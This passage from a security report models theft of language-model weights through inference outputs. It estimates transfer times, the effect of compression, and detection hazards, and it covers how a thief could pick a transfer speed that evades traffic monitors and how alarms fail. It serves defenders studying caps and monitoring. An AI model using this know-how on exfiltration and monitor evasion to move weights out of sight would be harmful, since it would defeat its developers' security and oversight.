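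**T = 3.6 TB / 600 MB a day = 6,000 days**

With p at 0.1 percent a day, the thief has a 0.25 percent chance of finishing. If the file shrinks to one thirty-second of its size, the transfer takes 187.5 days and succeeds 83 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues also considered services that produce other media, which raise the thief's rate. Their inputs give these results:

| Daily output per user | Thief's rate | Full-size file | Chance of success | File at 1/32 | Chance of success |
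|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 600 MB a day | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 187.5 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 31 GB a day | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| The same and 30 minutes of voice | 607 GB a day | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | almost 100% |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB a day | 3.7 hours | almost 100% | 7 minutes | almost 100% |

Shrinking the file changes the outcome only if users receive nothing but text. If each user also receives an image a day, the thief will probably succeed even with the full file. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from the ones that assemble images and sound. With these inputs, the separation would make the transfer take 51 times as long.

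Almost every input is a guess. The researchers arrived at 200,000 accounts by assuming that a thief could hold 0.2 percent of all accounts without looking suspicious. They took the figure of a tenth of the output from a published result for text and, for simplicity, applied it to images, voice and video. They call the 0.1 percent chance of detection "highly situational" and chose a low value because they expected thieves to adjust their activity to avoid detection.

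These results depend heavily on the guess that p, the daily chance of detection, is 0.1 percent, which means detection takes 1,000 days on average. Raising p to 1 percent would cut the chance of stealing the smaller file from 83 to 15 percent, while lowering it to 0.01 percent would give even the full-size file a 55 percent chance of getting out.

The thief's share of the traffic matters just as much. The company sends 3 TB of text a day to its 100 million users, and the thief in this scenario takes one part in 5,000 of it. The output checks described earlier would hold a careful thief to at most 0.5 percent of the traffic, or 15 GB a day. At that rate the full-size file takes 240 days instead of 6,000, and the thief succeeds 79 percent of the time. The 6,000-day figure therefore depends on a limit on the thief's accounts, and no cap enforces that limit.

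### How far the compression evidence reaches

Shrinking 16-bit parameters to one thirty-second of their size leaves half a bit per parameter. Brown and colleagues tested how well shrunken models answer questions, but only on two small Qwen2 models. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than 16 bits | MMLU score |
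|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits. The paper rounds this compression up to 16-fold. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier workshop version by Brown and Mazeika, gave the same figure. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits. Part of that loss may be recoverable, because the larger model received only a twentieth as much training afterward to repair the damage.

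The theft scenario assumes half a bit, just below the lowest level that anyone tested on tasks. That test used only the smaller model, which had already lost eight points at that level.

The paper's largest figure, a 160-fold reduction, has weaker support. It comes from compressing Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per parameter, which kept the average error in the weights very low. But Brown and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test the compressed model on any tasks, and a low average weight error doesn't guarantee a working model. They also found that weight error fell as models in the Pythia family got larger. This raises the concern that frontier models may shrink further than small ones, but task results are needed to confirm it.

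A defender doesn't have to settle this to see the problem. In the text-only case, a copy at 4.25 bits, close to a format that many developers already serve, takes 1,594 days and gets out 20 percent of the time. At 1.15 bits it takes 431 days and gets out 65 percent of the time. (As values of the divisor k, both reductions count from the 16-bit file.)

Brown and colleagues also tried to make a model harder to compress by training it differently. The compressed file grew by only 3 to 10 percent, which would lower the 83 percent chance of success to between 81 and 82 percent. They consider watermarks in the weights more promising. A watermark can show when and where a copy was stolen, even after further training, though they didn't test it against deliberate removal. Watermarks help investigators after a theft but don't change T or p.

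### When faster transfers are easier to notice

Brown and colleagues list the fixed value of p as a limitation, since more activity by the thief might make detection more likely. The simplest correction adds a term for speed to the hazard rate:

**hazard rate = a + bR**

Here a is the daily chance of discovery that comes from the thief's presence alone, for example because an administrator finds the intrusion. The term bR is the chance that the outgoing data itself gives the theft away. Multiplying the hazard by the transfer time, S/R, gives:

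**chance of success = exp(−(aS/R + bS))**

The term bS does not depend on R, so each terabyte carries the same risk however slowly it leaves. A thief who slows down gains nothing and spends more days exposed to a. A lower cap therefore always helps the defender.

The outcome is different if detection gets disproportionately easier as the transfer speeds up. A small extra flow may disappear in the ordinary ups and downs of traffic, while a large one stands out. With a hazard rate of a + bR²:

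**chance of success = exp(−(aS/R + bSR))**

Going slowly now reduces one risk and increases the other. The thief's best speed is the one at which the two are equal:

**R = √(a/b)**

A cap on transfer speed lowers a thief's chance of success only if it is below the speed the thief would choose without it.

The table compares the two cases for the 2 TB file, using illustrative rather than measured values. In both cases, a is 0.01 per day. In the linear case, b is 0.1 per terabyte. In the squared case, b is 1 when R is in terabytes per day, which makes the thief's best speed 100 GB per day.

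| Cap | Linear: a + bR | Squared, thief fills the cap | Squared, thief picks the best speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB a day | 80% | 13% | 67% |
| 500 GB a day | 79% | 35% | 67% |
| 100 GB a day | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 50 GB a day | 55% | 61% | 61% |
| 20 GB a day | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| 10 GB a day | 11% | 13% | 13% |

In both cases, cutting the cap from 100 GB to 10 GB a day lowers the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 67 percent to between 11 and 13 percent. But if the risk grows with the square of the speed, the tenfold cut from 1 TB to 100 GB a day does not lower the chance for a thief who knows how the monitoring works.

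The best rate, √(a/b), doesn't depend on file size, so a thief has no reason to send a larger file faster. Caulfield (2025), in *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game*, found the same pattern in a model where an alert goes off when traffic on a link exceeds its average by a chosen margin. As the amount of data grew, the thief's best plan lengthened from 40–50 rounds to 280–350, while the rate stayed roughly constant. A thief who needs the whole file has to send every part undetected, so the chances of success for each part multiply. In the squared case above, doubling the file to 4 TB lowers the chance of success from 67 to 45 percent.

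Caulfield's model also includes the cost of inspections. The tightest margin stopped almost all theft, but it set off so many false alarms that the inspections cost more than the theft they prevented. The best defense put the tightest margins on the links with the steadiest traffic, where an alarm is more likely to indicate theft. The model assumes that any alert on the thief's route stops the transfer immediately, but Caulfield notes that real staff may dismiss an alert as false, which would give the thief more time.

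Varying the alert threshold at random may also help the defender. According to the survey *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), Durkota and colleagues found in 2017 that this reduced data loss by 30 percent compared with a fixed threshold.

### Measurements from output checks

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) provides some evidence on how detection depends on the speed of a leak. It tests a monitor that builds on the output checks from the previous section and adds up small irregularities across answers. The tests used four open models and simulated leaks of different speeds, with up to 250 answers per run.

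On Qwen3-32B, raising the leak from 0.0258 to 0.0474 bits per token, a factor of 1.8, cut the median time to an alarm from 85 answers to 30, a factor of 2.8. The slower leak therefore released about one and a half times as much data before the alarm. The amounts would have been equal if the hazard were proportional to the leak's speed. At 0.0103 bits per token, the monitor raised an alarm in only 5.6 percent of runs.

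These results look more like the squared case than the linear one, at least for this monitor. But they come from a single model, and the 1,000 runs at each speed all reuse the same 250 answers.

Detection also varied widely between models. When the simulated thief knew the most about the checks, the monitor almost never caught the leak on two of the four models, whose answers vary more even without tampering. The fastest leak the monitor mostly missed carried 0.0464 bits per token. At that rate, a service that sends out 500 billion tokens a day (1 TB at two bytes per token) would take about 690 days to leak the 2 TB file, even if every answer carried stolen data.

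The test also contradicts the assumption of a constant daily chance of detection. If the chance of an alarm were the same at every answer and the median were 85 answers, a tenth of the alarms would come within 13 answers and another tenth after more than 282. On Qwen3-32B, the middle 80 percent of alarms came between 67 and 116 answers. The monitor takes time to gather evidence, then almost always raises an alarm fairly soon.

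In a simple model of this, no one acts until three warnings have come one after another, each with its own constant hazard. The next table compares this model with one that needs only a single warning, when the average time until someone acts is 20 days in both.

| Length of transfer | One warning is enough | Three warnings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 78% succeed | 96% succeed |
| 20 days | 37% succeed | 42% succeed |
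| 60 days | 5% succeed | 0.6% succeed |

If detection depends on suspicion building up over time, a fast theft is more likely to succeed than the constant-hazard formula predicts, and a slow one is less likely to. A strict cap on transfer speed therefore reduces the chance of success by more than the formula predicts.

Companies often want several warnings before they act, to avoid accusing innocent people. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models this for employees who visit decoy systems. In every setup where the comparison was possible, detected cases took longer to catch on average with three stages of suspicion than with two. With the same number of decoys, a third stage reduced false accusations. But catching 99 percent of the real offenders then required more decoys, which outweighed that reduction.

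### Why p is hard to know

A company can't work out p from its own past incidents, because thefts that nobody noticed are missing from the record. Using a number from elsewhere is risky, since p depends on choices that differ between companies, such as how many false alarms they tolerate. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) tested detectors for a different kind of leak and found that the fewer false alarms they are allowed, the faster a leak has to be before they detect it. A security team that makes an alarm less sensitive to reduce false alarms is therefore lowering p for slow transfers, perhaps without knowing by how much.

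Broken monitoring causes a more serious error. Suppose there is an even chance that the alarm works, with p at 10 percent, or doesn't work at all. The average p is 5 percent, which suggests that a 20-day transfer succeeds 36 percent of the time. The correct figure is 56 percent:

**0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.9)^20 = 0.56**

For a 200-day transfer, using the average gives a chance of almost zero, but the real chance is still 50 percent. No cap can reduce the thief's chance of success below the probability that the alarm doesn't work, unless the transfer takes so long that the thief gives up or the model loses its value. Checking that alarms work may therefore help more than tightening a cap that is already strict.

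### Rehearsing a theft

The most direct way to measure p is to stage a theft with dummy data. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did this at a large infrastructure organization in 2022 (CISA, 2023). During a three-month assessment, its team ran 13 test events meant to provoke a reaction. One sent 1 GB of mock sensitive data to an outside system. Nobody reacted, although CISA judged the organization's security to be mature.

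In a later exercise, described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a filter probably blocked the team's first attempt to send 1 GB, but a second attempt succeeded. The organization cut off the team's access hours afterward. The team also created a powerful new account, which went unnoticed because someone had disabled the alert for it. After the organization turned the alert back on, the team repeated the step and the alert appeared. A rehearsal can therefore raise p as well as measure it.

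A one-gigabyte test transfer is too small to show how a company would handle the theft of a large model. At 100 GB a day, it finishes in 14 minutes, and even a defender with a respectable 5 percent chance of detection per day would miss it 99.95 percent of the time. A useful rehearsal has to send data at the rate the cap allows for days or weeks, without telling the staff who watch the network in advance.

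CISA has run long exercises of this kind, called SILENTSHIELD, to measure how long an intruder could stay unnoticed. SecurityWeek reported that security staff at one federal agency still hadn't identified the team after five months. If there are no detections in n days, a common statistical rule puts p below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Five months is about 150 days, so p was probably below 2 percent a day. This estimate is for the whole intrusion, not for a bulk transfer, which might have been easier to detect.

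When a company does detect some of its rehearsals, it can estimate the hazard directly:

**λ = number of detections / total days of rehearsed transfer**

Suppose a lab stages ten 20-day transfers. It catches six, after eight days on average, and the other four run to the end. The transfers run for a total of 6 × 8 + 4 × 20 = 128 days, so the estimated detection rate λ is 6/128, or 4.7 percent a day. With only six detections, the true rate could easily be 3 or 7 percent.

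The company can estimate a and b separately by running rehearsals at two speeds. If the hazard is 2 percent a day at 100 GB a day and 1.1 percent a day at 10 GB a day, the linear formula gives a = 0.01 per day and b = 0.1 per terabyte, the values used in the illustration above. The company needs to test a third speed to find out whether the linear or the squared formula fits better.

Low values of p take a long time to measure. Ten detections require about 900 days of rehearsal if p is 1.1 percent a day, and 10,000 days if it is 0.1 percent, as Brown and colleagues assumed. Running many rehearsals at once would save time, but the combined traffic would be easier to notice than that of a single theft. In practice, a company can show that its p is not tiny, but it can hardly distinguish 0.1 percent from 0.01 percent.

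The uncertainty is greatest for the most skilled attackers, whose methods a rehearsal may not reproduce. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* avoids estimating p, since its caps are supposed to work even if p is zero. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also avoids estimating p, by proving a limit on how much data a thief can send without getting caught. According to the paper, nothing stronger can be proved without assumptions about when and how often the thief sends data.
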